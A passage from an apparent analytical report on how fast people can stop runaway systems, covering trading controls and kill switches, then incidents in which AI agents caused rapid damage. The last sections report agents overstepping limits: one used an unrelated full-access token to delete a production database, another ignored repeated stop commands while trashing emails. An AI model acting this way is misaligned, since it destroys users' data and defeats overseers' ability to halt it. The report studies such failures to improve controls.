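On either explanation, people are too slow to intervene. The events in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, about as long as an older person takes to choose between two arrow keys. The damage lasted longer, with the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaging 0.58% in the minute after an event, compared with 0.24% in the minute before.

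Slightly slower markets would not help people keep up. Johnson describes a new exchange that sent orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, delaying them by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A simple human reaction takes about 600 times as long as that delay.

### People and trading agents in one market

Researchers have also put people and trading programs in the same experimental market. Usually half the participants are buyers and half are sellers, each with a private limit on the price they can accept. In 2001 Das and colleagues slowed their programs to roughly human speed. *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fast programs became active about once a second and the slow ones about once every five seconds. The programs still made more money than the people, so speed was not their only advantage.

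Later experiments gave programs different speeds. In one, human traders obtained a smaller share of the possible gains when the programs were faster. In another, programs much faster than people traded mostly with each other, while people traded mostly with other people. If real markets divide in the same way, human traders may take no part in most of the trades that go wrong and so have little chance to notice them.

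*Fools Rush In* (Hanifan and Cartlidge, 2019) simulated several trading strategies, taking into account how long each takes to compute. A very simple strategy, which just improves slightly on the best current price, beat a sophisticated one that had often won when researchers ignored computing time. This gives firms some reason to prefer fast, simple programs, which may be the least able to detect that something is wrong.

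These experiments measured how well people compete with machines. No participant had to supervise a program or stop a faulty one, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear power

Because people can be slow to respond, nuclear engineers design plants so that safety does not depend on quick human action. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators. The 30 minutes start at the first indication that protective action is necessary, and operators may still act during that time.

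According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, the American standard for operator actions, ANS-58.8, is meant to ensure that a plant's design gives operators as much time as people have been shown to need. If an action is needed sooner than that, it must be automatic.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been working on the question of how long operators take to respond since 1978, when existing plants relied on them in some emergencies. Its *Item B-17* describes reactors where, after a pipe broke, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting water to recirculating it. The time they had to do this depended on the size of the break.

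Agreeing on a time limit proved difficult. People drafting the early American criteria admitted that they lacked adequate data, according to an NRC document. When NRC staff proposed to adopt the 1994 version of the standard, the NRC's advisory committee objected that its technical basis was not available for review. Such time limits may therefore rest on engineering judgement as much as on measurement.

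Even so, the principle is useful. If Knight had followed it, automatic controls would have had to keep its losses tolerable for the first 30 minutes without help from staff. Knight lost an estimated $250 million to $310 million in that time, based on the models in the previous section.

### Human approval of an AI agent's decisions

A person can approve a machine's decisions in advance instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, tested this with a personal trading agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent has run since August 2026, trading simulated money at live market prices. Ordinary code checks its trading rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night, a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the rules.

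For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change proposed in the nightly review before it took effect. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed a set of fixed checks, one of which prevented the agent from giving itself more authority to trade.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from the nightly review | 6 proposed, 4 approved | 56 applied |
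| Time from proposal to outcome | Median 8.8 hours, range 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About 2 minutes |
| Rejected by a person | 2 | None in advance |
| Rejected by the fixed checks | 0 | 0 |

Zhang rejected the agent's two proposals to buy more semiconductor shares after their prices had risen, because Zhang expected the prices to fall back. The fixed checks could not have settled this disagreement, and it is unclear who was right because the paper does not report the account's returns.

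Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules that the agent had added on its own during the autonomous period, typically after about eight days. Some removals may have had other reasons, but they suggest that automatic approval partly postponed human review instead of replacing it. With real money, a bad rule could cause large losses in those eight days.

Approval also delayed some individual orders. In a note to itself, the agent estimated that approval for orders in volatile stocks took about 20 to 120 minutes, and that prices often moved past the intended level in the meantime. In one case, it meant to sell above $1,050 but sold at $1,038. In another, it meant to buy below $1,030 but paid $1,034. These differences are only about 1% and 0.4%, and the agent chose the examples itself. They still show that waiting for a person costs money, and it would cost much more for a strategy that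 depends on speed.

The comparison is not a proper experiment. Market conditions changed between the two periods, the approval period produced only six proposals, and Zhang both operated the system and was the paper's lead author.

The study may be more informative about detection. Four of the agent's strategies stayed in draft form for days, so their stop-loss rules were inactive, but every screen showed them as normal. Another time, the system displayed an order's submission time as the time of the trade, and Zhang misunderstood the position for 17 hours. The system also recorded orders that the broker never accepted, which Zhang discovered by reading the log. In each case, the person in charge knew the system extremely well and had strong reason to look for faults.

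People who approve orders in advance can also miss a fault that arises later. A person reviewing Knight's 212 parent orders would presumably have approved them all, and nobody could have approved the resulting 4 million trades one by one.

### Why people look for the cause first

People responsible for a misbehaving system have several good reasons to look for the cause before shutting it down, so it may be unfair to criticise Knight's staff for not simply disconnecting the router.

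Stopping a trading system does immediate and certain harm, while the harm from letting it run is uncertain. Customers' orders go unfilled, and the person who stopped the system has to explain why. If the problem turns out to be minor, that person's shutdown will have done the most visible damage of the day. An employee who keeps investigating is less exposed to blame, at least at first, because investigating faults is part of the job.

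People also seem to need a diagnosis to decide what to stop, and a narrower stop requires more diagnosis. Knight's staff reportedly looked through eight sets of software. Until they knew which one was at fault, the only sure way to end the problem was to disconnect all eight, and a technician may not have the authority to halt most of a firm's business.

The cause may look minor, too, especially while the program's own trading makes its positions look profitable.

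A rough calculation shows that these impressions were misleading. Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was about $4.6 million per trading day, and it lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the failure. Shutting down the whole firm for a day would therefore have cost less in revenue than half a minute of the failure at that average rate. Under the square-root model, it would have cost about as much as the first two minutes.

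Stopping was worthwhile even if Knight's staff were unsure that something was badly wrong. On either model, continuing from 9:40 to 9:50 cost Knight roughly $90 million to $100 million. A 5% chance of losing that much is about as bad as losing a day's revenue for certain. This comparison leaves out customers who might have left after an unexplained shutdown, so the real threshold for stopping was probably higher than 5%, but several large brokers stopped sending orders to Knight anyway.

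The staff did not have these figures. They could wait five minutes at a time, each time believing they were close to an answer. Delays that each look reasonable can add up to 45 minutes without anyone deciding to wait that long.

Looking for the cause before stopping the system is sometimes the right choice. A firm that disconnected its systems at every unexplained position would lose a lot of business, and if most of its alarms were false, its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. The argument for stopping first is strongest when losses can grow quickly and a pause would cost the firm little.

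People can also be tempted to override an automatic stop, as the Goldman Sachs employee did who lifted several of the firm's message blocks.

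## Whether automatic limits, kill switches and trading halts work

When Knight failed in August 2012, American law already required brokers to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, its market access rule, in 2010, and Knight had been subject to it for about a year. The firm had several working checks and a signed certificate, but none of its controls could block an order leaving its router.

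Regulators and exchanges have added many controls since then. There is good evidence that the firms regulators examined have these controls and that the controls catch some errors. It is much harder to show that runaway programs now cause smaller losses.

### What the rules require

Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or lend their access to customers. According to the Chicago Fed, the concern behind the rule was that some brokers reportedly let customers send orders straight to an exchange without adequate limits. The rule requires automatic checks that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, has an out-of-bounds price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

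Brokers set their own thresholds. A single limit for all of them would make little sense, because one that suits Goldman Sachs would have let HanMag lose its capital many times over. But a broker can also appear to comply while setting its limit too high to ever stop a faulty program in time.

The European standard, RTS 6, is more detailed. It took effect in January 2018 under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) summarises its main requirements. Article 15 requires pre-trade limits on price, order size, the number of messages, and market and credit risk. It also requires the repeated execution limit that FIA recommends, which pauses a strategy until a person restarts it. Article 17 requires firms to monitor their exposure continuously after trading.

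Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Cancelling those orders would probably have done little at Knight, where millions of orders had already been executed. A kill switch stops a program like Knight's only if it also blocks new orders. The FCA describes the requirement both as cancelling unexecuted orders and as disabling trading, so a firm that follows its guidance should be able to do both.

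The European definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders to exchanges. It would probably have covered Knight's router, which also split orders and chose their sizes. A simpler router might not be covered, although it could repeat an order by mistake just as easily.

RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits in advance on how much a newly installed algorithm can trade, in how many securities and on how many exchanges. This is sensible because new software is more likely to contain undiscovered faults. But the limits would have helped Knight only if they had covered the whole router, because the fault was on the one server that had not received the new code.

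The main controls act at different points:

| Control | Where it acts | Main source of the requirement | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | In the firm's or broker's software, before an order leaves | Rule 15c3-5, RTS 6 Article 15 | An order that would break the limit |
| Post-trade monitoring | At the firm, after trades | RTS 6 Article 17 | An alert, usually followed by a person's decision |
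| Firm's kill switch | On the firm's connections to exchanges | RTS 6 Article 12 | A person or a preset threshold |
| Exchange kill switch | At one exchange | The exchange's own rules, and a separate European standard for exchanges | A person or a preset threshold |
| Price band | On all American exchanges that trade the stock | The limit up-limit down plan | A price at the edge of the band |

### How a pre-trade limit works

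Suppose a firm limits its gross position to $10 million. It has bought $7 million of shares and has orders for another $2.5 million waiting in the market. Its trading program now generates an order for $0.8 million more.

1. The order reaches the firm's gateway, the last server before the exchange.
2. The gateway adds up the filled trades, the waiting orders and the new order, which come to $10.3 million.
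3. It compares this total with the limit and rejects the order, so the exchange never receives it.
4. The program receives a rejection message, and the firm's staff receive an alert.
5. If the firm cancels a waiting order or sells some shares, the gateway lowers the total and the program can trade again.

A gateway that counted only filled trades would get a total of $7.8 million and let the order through. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits with this weakness.

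A position limit must also apply to all servers combined. Knight's router ran on eight servers, and if each had enforced its own $10 million limit, the firm could have built up a position of $80 million. A shared count avoids this, but the servers then have to exchange information before each order, which takes time.

### How an exchange kill switch works

Each trading firm sends orders to an exchange under an identifier. The firm, or the clearing broker financially responsible for its trades, can set a threshold for that identifier. The exchange keeps a running total of the firm's trading and typically sends warnings as the total approaches the threshold.

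When the total passes the threshold, or an authorised person gives the command, the exchange rejects new orders under that identifier and cancels the waiting ones. It reports each cancellation so the firm can work out what it still owns. The firm cannot trade there again until someone authorised to restore its access does so.

CME Group and other American exchanges introduced kill switches of this kind in the years after Knight's failure, and the Korea Exchange did so after HanMag's. They are useful because they do not depend on the faulty firm's software or on its staff understanding the fault. If the *Wall Street Journal*'s account is right, the NYSE cut Knight off before Knight's staff could stop the orders.

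The main weakness of controls run by exchanges is that each exchange controls only its own market. American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a router that one exchange has cut off may send its orders to the others. The Chicago Fed found that at times nobody could see a firm's whole position, because firms traded on several exchanges and sometimes used several clearing brokers. Some exchanges also reported filled trades within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day.

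Whether a limit applies to the net or gross position also matters. Knight's long and short positions nearly balanced, so its net position was about $350 million, compared with a gross position of $6.65 billion. A $500 million threshold on the net position would never have triggered, even if one exchange had handled all of Knight's trades.

### What regulators found at trading firms

In 2012 an order could be checked by the trading firm, the clearing broker and the exchange. Three checks add little more protection than one if each firm expects another to catch the errors. The Chicago Fed found that some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks. Some exchanges' checks, however, could not stop every erroneous order.

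A few firms told the Chicago Fed that they adapted old code into new strategies and started trading with it within minutes. At one, an algorithm ran out of control, and the firm added pre-trade checks in response. A second algorithm then ran out of control because of a bug someone introduced while fixing the first. The case supports having limits outside the trading program, since repairs can create new faults. The evidence would be stronger if the Chicago Fed had reported whether the added checks reduced the second loss.

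The Chicago Fed listed four controls that might have contained the loss at Knight: a cap on the number of orders in a given period, a limit on the day's position, a limit on losses, and a kill switch. The first two look most promising because either could have stopped the router quickly. A loss limit might have acted late while the router's orders were moving prices in Knight's favour. A manual kill switch would have required a decision that Knight's staff struggled to make.

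By 2018 every firm that the FCA reviewed had controls in the main areas covered by Article 15. But some were much cruder than others:

| Control | Basic version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Market and credit risk | One limit for all trading throughout the day | Separate limits for short periods, such as 15 minutes, or for each security |
| Order size | A fixed limit for each client or strategy | A limit that adjusts to the security's usual trading volume |
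| Messages | One total for the whole day | Totals for short periods or for each security |
| Price | A comparison with the current market price | A comparison that also estimates the order's own price impact |

The shorter periods stop a runaway program after far fewer messages. Suppose a firm normally sends messages at a steady rate and sets its limit at twice the normal number for the period. If a program malfunctions at the open, a 15-minute limit stops it once it has sent as many messages as the firm normally sends in half an hour. A daily limit lets it send two days' worth, which is 26 times as many because an American trading day contains 26 periods of 15 minutes.

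The FCA also found that some firms applied the same limits to many clients or strategies, often at levels far above normal activity. It warned that limits that are hard to change tend to end up too high. It preferred to let certain trading staff adjust specific limits within a range agreed with the firm's risk managers. This seems reasonable, but the adjustments should expire automatically. Otherwise a firm can loosen a limit during a crisis and forget to tighten it, as Citigroup did.

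Some firms issued alerts when a program reached 50% and 80% of a limit, which the FCA considered good practice. These alerts help when a position grows over hours. If Knight had set a limit of $200 million, its router would have reached 80% of it after about 64 seconds at its average pace and the full limit 16 seconds later. A person can't investigate in 16 seconds, so the alert is useful only if an automatic block follows.

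The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, the firm's internal gateway blocked any order that broke a limit. Knight needed a control at that point. The firms also introduced algorithms slowly, and some started with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

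The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Simulated tests at some firms covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the seller had developed the algorithms.

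This evidence about specialist firms is encouraging but limited. The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It did not describe testing the firms' systems with erroneous orders, and its published findings do not cover kill switches. Knight's own review before its failure had also found that its controls worked as intended.

More recent findings at large banks are less reassuring. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated on 2 November 2026, lists algorithmic trading controls among its main areas of concern. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that the regulator had found failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. Banks therefore still acquire positions by mistake almost nine years after RTS 6 took effect, although RTS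 6 may have made such positions smaller or rarer.

### What price bands can stop

When Knight failed, exchanges paused trading in a large stock after its price had moved by 10% within five minutes. The current system, limit up-limit down, began later, in April 2013, and prevents individual American shares from trading outside a price band.

The band follows the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, so it limits how fast a price can move but not how far. If a faulty program pushes a price up steadily, the five-minute average is roughly the price from two and a half minutes earlier, so the price reaches the edge of a 5% band only if it rises by about 2% a minute. At just under that pace, the price could double in about 35 minutes without triggering a trading pause.

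The prices of 37 stocks that Knight traded moved by more than 10% during the 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A steady rise of 10% over that time is about 0.2% a minute. The bands might have stopped a few of the sharpest moves, but Knight could have acquired most of its positions without prices reaching them.

Price bands are much better suited to an error like HanMag's, in which the prices themselves were absurd.

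### Trading halts on 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American shares fell sharply after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products that day, an average of almost three each. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, many of them funds whose prices had fallen much further than the shares they held.

When a fund trades for less than the shares it holds, arbitrageurs normally buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning some shares had not started trading and others were paused, so it was difficult to value a fund or sell the shares it held. The pauses gave buyers of each security more time, but they probably also weakened the arbitrage that keeps fund and share prices in line. Exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen.

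It is hard to tell whether the pauses did more harm than good, because they were most common in securities whose prices were already the most disorderly. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused securities would therefore make the pauses look worse than they were.

In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared changes in similar securities with and without a pause. They found that a pause on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders establish a new price, but that volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider afterwards. A pause may therefore help correct a wrong price without calming the market.

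### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists have long worried about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) used a theoretical model to show that traders may bring their orders forward for fear of being unable to trade later. This could speed up the price fall that the halt was meant to limit.

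The evidence is mixed. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwanese shares, whose daily price moves were capped. Prices accelerated strongly as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. This does not fit very well with the usual worry that traders will rush to sell before a limit stops them, since that fear should be greatest when prices are falling.

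China's experience with trading halts in January 2016 is more alarming. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7%. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days. On the second of those days, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the pause ending. The authorities then suspended the rule.

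The narrow gap between China's two thresholds may have been a large part of the problem. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. The first two American thresholds are 7% and 13%, so traders have less reason to expect a second halt soon after the first. In March 2020 the American market reached the first threshold on four days but never the second. The two markets differ in many other ways, so these episodes do not prove that the wider gap prevented a second halt.

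The magnet effect matters much more for a panic than for a runaway program. An approaching halt would not have made Knight's router send orders faster. Other traders might have traded faster, but only if the router had moved prices close enough to a halt threshold for them to notice.

### Objections to kill switches

The most common objection to kill switches is that they can stop a firm partway through a trade. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of an exchange-traded fund and starts selling $10 million of borrowed shares to protect itself against a fall. If a kill switch cuts it off after $4 million of sales, the other $6 million is unprotected. A 2% fall before the firm reconnects would cost it $120,000.

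One solution is a mode that lets a firm cancel orders and reduce its positions but not add to them. In this example, the market maker could sell $6 million of the fund. It could not finish selling the borrowed shares, even though doing so would make the firm safer, because the sale would increase its short position. The mode also needs an accurate record of the firm's positions. Knight's risk monitor was inaccurate during the failure, so a mode that relied on it might have allowed the wrong orders.

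A kill switch can also remove a market maker when other traders most need one. The risk is serious if many firms use similar loss limits, because one sharp fall could disconnect them all at once. The flash crash showed that even a little selling can move a price when few buyers remain.

Graduated limits reduce the risk of stopping a program that is working properly, because they slow it first. Suppose Knight had halved the router's pace when its gross position reached $100 million and, from $160 million, allowed only orders that reduced the position. Starting at its average pace, the router would have reached the first limit after 40 seconds and the second after 88, when the position would have stopped growing. A properly working program having an unusually busy minute could have continued at half speed.

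A firm like Knight could tolerate many false alarms from an automatic limit. The failure cost about as much as the revenue Knight would have lost in 3,900 unnecessary ten-minute stops, or one every trading day for 15 years. Daily stops would also have left Knight unable to close some positions and driven some customers away, but it could still have afforded a much more sensitive limit than it had.

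Staff may also be afraid to use the kill switch. RTS 6 partly addresses this by requiring compliance staff to have contact with someone who can cancel the firm's orders, so people outside the trading desk can report a problem. But a phone call adds to the response time, and the person who answers may still want an explanation before cancelling anything.

Firms could adopt a written rule in advance that requires any technician on duty to disconnect a system once it has built up an unexplained position above a certain size, and protects them from punishment if the alarm proves false. This would make a difficult judgement much simpler. An automatic trigger could disconnect the system without waiting for a technician, but somebody must still choose the threshold and decide when trading can resume. Restoring access requires as much care as removing it, as Goldman's lifted message blocks show.

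### AI agents and market-wide kill switches

British regulators have recently begun to ask whether these controls suit AI agents. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a person to check every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility might be needed.

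In the speech, Breeden also raised the possibility of controls similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question to explore and did not propose a rule. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported a more direct call from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey.

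Few financial firms yet give AI agents much freedom. The Bank and the FCA published a survey of firms' use of AI in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of those answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, noted that autonomous AI trading remained limited.

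On these figures, regulators have some time, but a firm can expand an agent's permissions much faster than a regulator can write a rule. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

The committee also warned that agents could amplify market stress even when each is working as intended. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, raised similar concerns and added that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A firm's own limits offer little protection against this, because every order may be within them.

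To prepare for this problem, the Bank is testing when AI agents herd, that is, buy or sell the same things at the same time. Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the simulations could also help to find remedies. One idea is to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives. This would be hard to enforce, since each firm would bear the cost of a more cautious agent while the whole market benefited.

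The main experiment is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In it, agents built on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and their choices are compared with those of simpler, rule-based programs. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. A separate BIS summary lists testing possible interventions as one of the project's aims.

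The comparison with rule-based programs matters because herding is not unique to AI. If language models herd no more than simple programs do, there is less reason for a special AI kill switch and more reason to improve existing halts. Language models might herd less if they rely more on their own analysis than on what other traders are doing. But many firms use the same few models, which could lead those firms to the same analysis.

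Project Logos will provide less evidence about failures like Knight's, because a portfolio manager decides what to own, while a runaway program can cause losses when software carries out that decision.

To stop only AI agents with a kill switch, exchanges would also need to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. RTS 6 already requires a trading firm to be able to identify the algorithm behind each of its orders, but an agent that logs into a customer's brokerage account may be indistinguishable from the customer.

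Such agents could become numerous enough to affect the whole market. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a suggestion that agents that influence customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches. Brokers are probably best placed to apply these controls, since they can limit an account's trading whether a person or a program is using it.

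A market-wide stop halts everybody's trading, so nobody has to identify the source of the fault first. It would also keep investors who had nothing to do with the fault from trading. Circuit breakers already do this when prices fall far enough, so a new switch would be worth having only if it could detect trouble earlier or stop fewer people.

### Why the savings are hard to measure

The clearest public example of limits catching an error is Citigroup's mistyped order, from which hard blocks removed $248 billion. But there is no good estimate of how much such controls have reduced losses across the market, partly because the errors they stop rarely become public, and because people might have corrected some of them anyway.

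The absence of large failures would not prove that automatic controls work. Suppose that failures as costly as Knight's happen at random, on average once every ten years. Even if no control had improved since 2012, there would be about a 25% chance of no such failure in the following 14 years. Firms have also changed how they test and install software, so better limits would not be the only cause of a real decline.

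Smaller errors would provide much better data because there are more of them. Researchers could compare firms or exchanges that introduced the same limit at different times and check whether erroneous trades became smaller soon afterwards. Citigroup would have been a natural first case, because its New York and London desks introduced limits on basket value nine years apart.

Regulators could assess whether automatic limits work by collecting anonymous reports of blocked orders, including each order's size and whether a person had intended it. The FCA found in 2018 that some firms did not even keep a formal log of limit breaches.

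## Incidents in which AI agents caused damage quickly

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command. Knight's staff had 45 minutes in which they could have reduced the loss by disconnecting the router, but PocketOS's founder had no chance to limit the damage because it was done before anyone knew about it.

Most publicly reported incidents with AI agents involve deleted data, and the losses are tiny compared with Knight's. They are still useful evidence about which ways of stopping an agent work.

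### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, writes in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

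To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer database and its routine backups.

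Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, a much faster response than Knight's, but it made no difference to the deletion. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the provider keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The deletion had only made the routine backups look unavailable. For more than 30 hours, however, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

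Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane complained that every Railway token effectively had full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both have a point, because a token limited to the live environment would have kept the agent away from everything else but might still have let it delete the live database.

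Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that many users on X thought user error by PocketOS was just as important. The article also describes a 30-hour outage, which seems to be a misreading. Crane had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, but customers were already working again with the old data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its safety rules. This is weak evidence about the cause, though press reports treated it as a confession, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rule the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent had deleted the volume without using git.

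### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had tried to stop an agent. Yue was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. Yue had asked it to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to.

This had worked on a small test inbox. In posts reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent replaces older parts of its conversation with a summary to save space. The agent lost the instruction to wait in the process and began moving old messages to the trash.

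At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from a phone what the agent was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 Yue told it to stop, but it kept running commands. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and ended the process there.

Yue quickly noticed the problem and decided what to do about it. Acting on that decision took almost all of the response time. In a laboratory, where participants have a working button, this last stage takes about a tenth of a second.

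It is unclear how many e-mails the agent removed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted" to delete them, and the entry relies on a single press report of Yue's account. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them.

### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency while trying to send a small tip. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the bot on OpenClaw and given it a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the bot's name and gave the bot about 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The bot began sending a few hundred dollars' worth to people who asked it for money on X.

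In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the bot's builder, who writes as pashpashpash, traced the mistake to a crash. A software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit and made the bot's conversation unusable, so the builder started a new one. The bot read its old messages and resumed tipping, but it no longer had a record of the 52 million tokens it already held. When a stranger asked for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

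Pash's explanation is more convincing than the one in Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, which is that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. The intended amount would have been worth about $250, a plausible tip, but the mistaken amount would have had to match the bot's entire holding by chance.

The size of the loss is also disputed. The bot put it at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), while Pash put it at $450,000. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. Even $40,000 overstates Pash's loss, since the bot had received nearly all of the tokens for free. Publicity about the mistake then brought in trading fees, and Pash reported that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

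### Other deletions and runaway bills

Several later cases resemble PocketOS's. In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it. The developer had given it unrestricted access, and backups saved only part of the data.

In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the loss came weeks before the planned release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup also failed, leaving months of editing to redo. If the reports are accurate, this did more lasting damage than the PocketOS deletion, though public accounts of it are less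 detailed.

Other agents caused damage more gradually. In September a developer claimed that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 470 files a second. If the pace was steady, a developer watching the agent could have saved about 90% of the files by stopping it after ten seconds.

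Cloud computing bills can also grow unnoticed. InfoQ (2026) describes a case from May in which someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent ran up charges on equipment far beyond what such a small network needed. Billing alerts arrive about a day after the spending, and InfoQ reports a pattern of agents or leaked credentials costing thousands of dollars before anyone notices. An agent that spends $200 an hour would spend $4,800 before the first alert. The owner has plenty of time to intervene but doesn't know there is a problem. A spending cap that automatically shuts the account off would solve this, although it might also shut off services the owner needs.

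Amazon is the largest company involved in a dispute over whether an AI agent was to blame for damage. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from one another, blames a 13-hour AWS outage on an agent that had an operator's credentials. Amazon publicly denied that the AI was at fault.

### How reliable these accounts are

Most of these accounts come from interested parties. Crane had contacted lawyers and had reason to emphasise the vendors' mistakes. Railway's explanation also promotes its tools for agents. At the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. The story of the 48,218 files is based on a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

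Incident databases add little independent evidence because they mostly collect the same press reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is an AI-generated summary that still refers to the loss of all backups and a 30-hour outage.

The number of incidents is also hard to interpret because nobody has published how many agent runs were uneventful, or how many destructive commands a permission check blocked. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That would be about one task in 5,000 if the cases came from a million comparable tasks, or about one in five million if they came from a billion.

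The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage. They are better evidence of how an attempt to stop an agent can fail, because one well-described example is enough to show that. Yue's case is the most useful because the screenshots show the time of each message.

### Streams of losses and single irreversible actions

The table compares the three best-documented incidents with Knight's failure.

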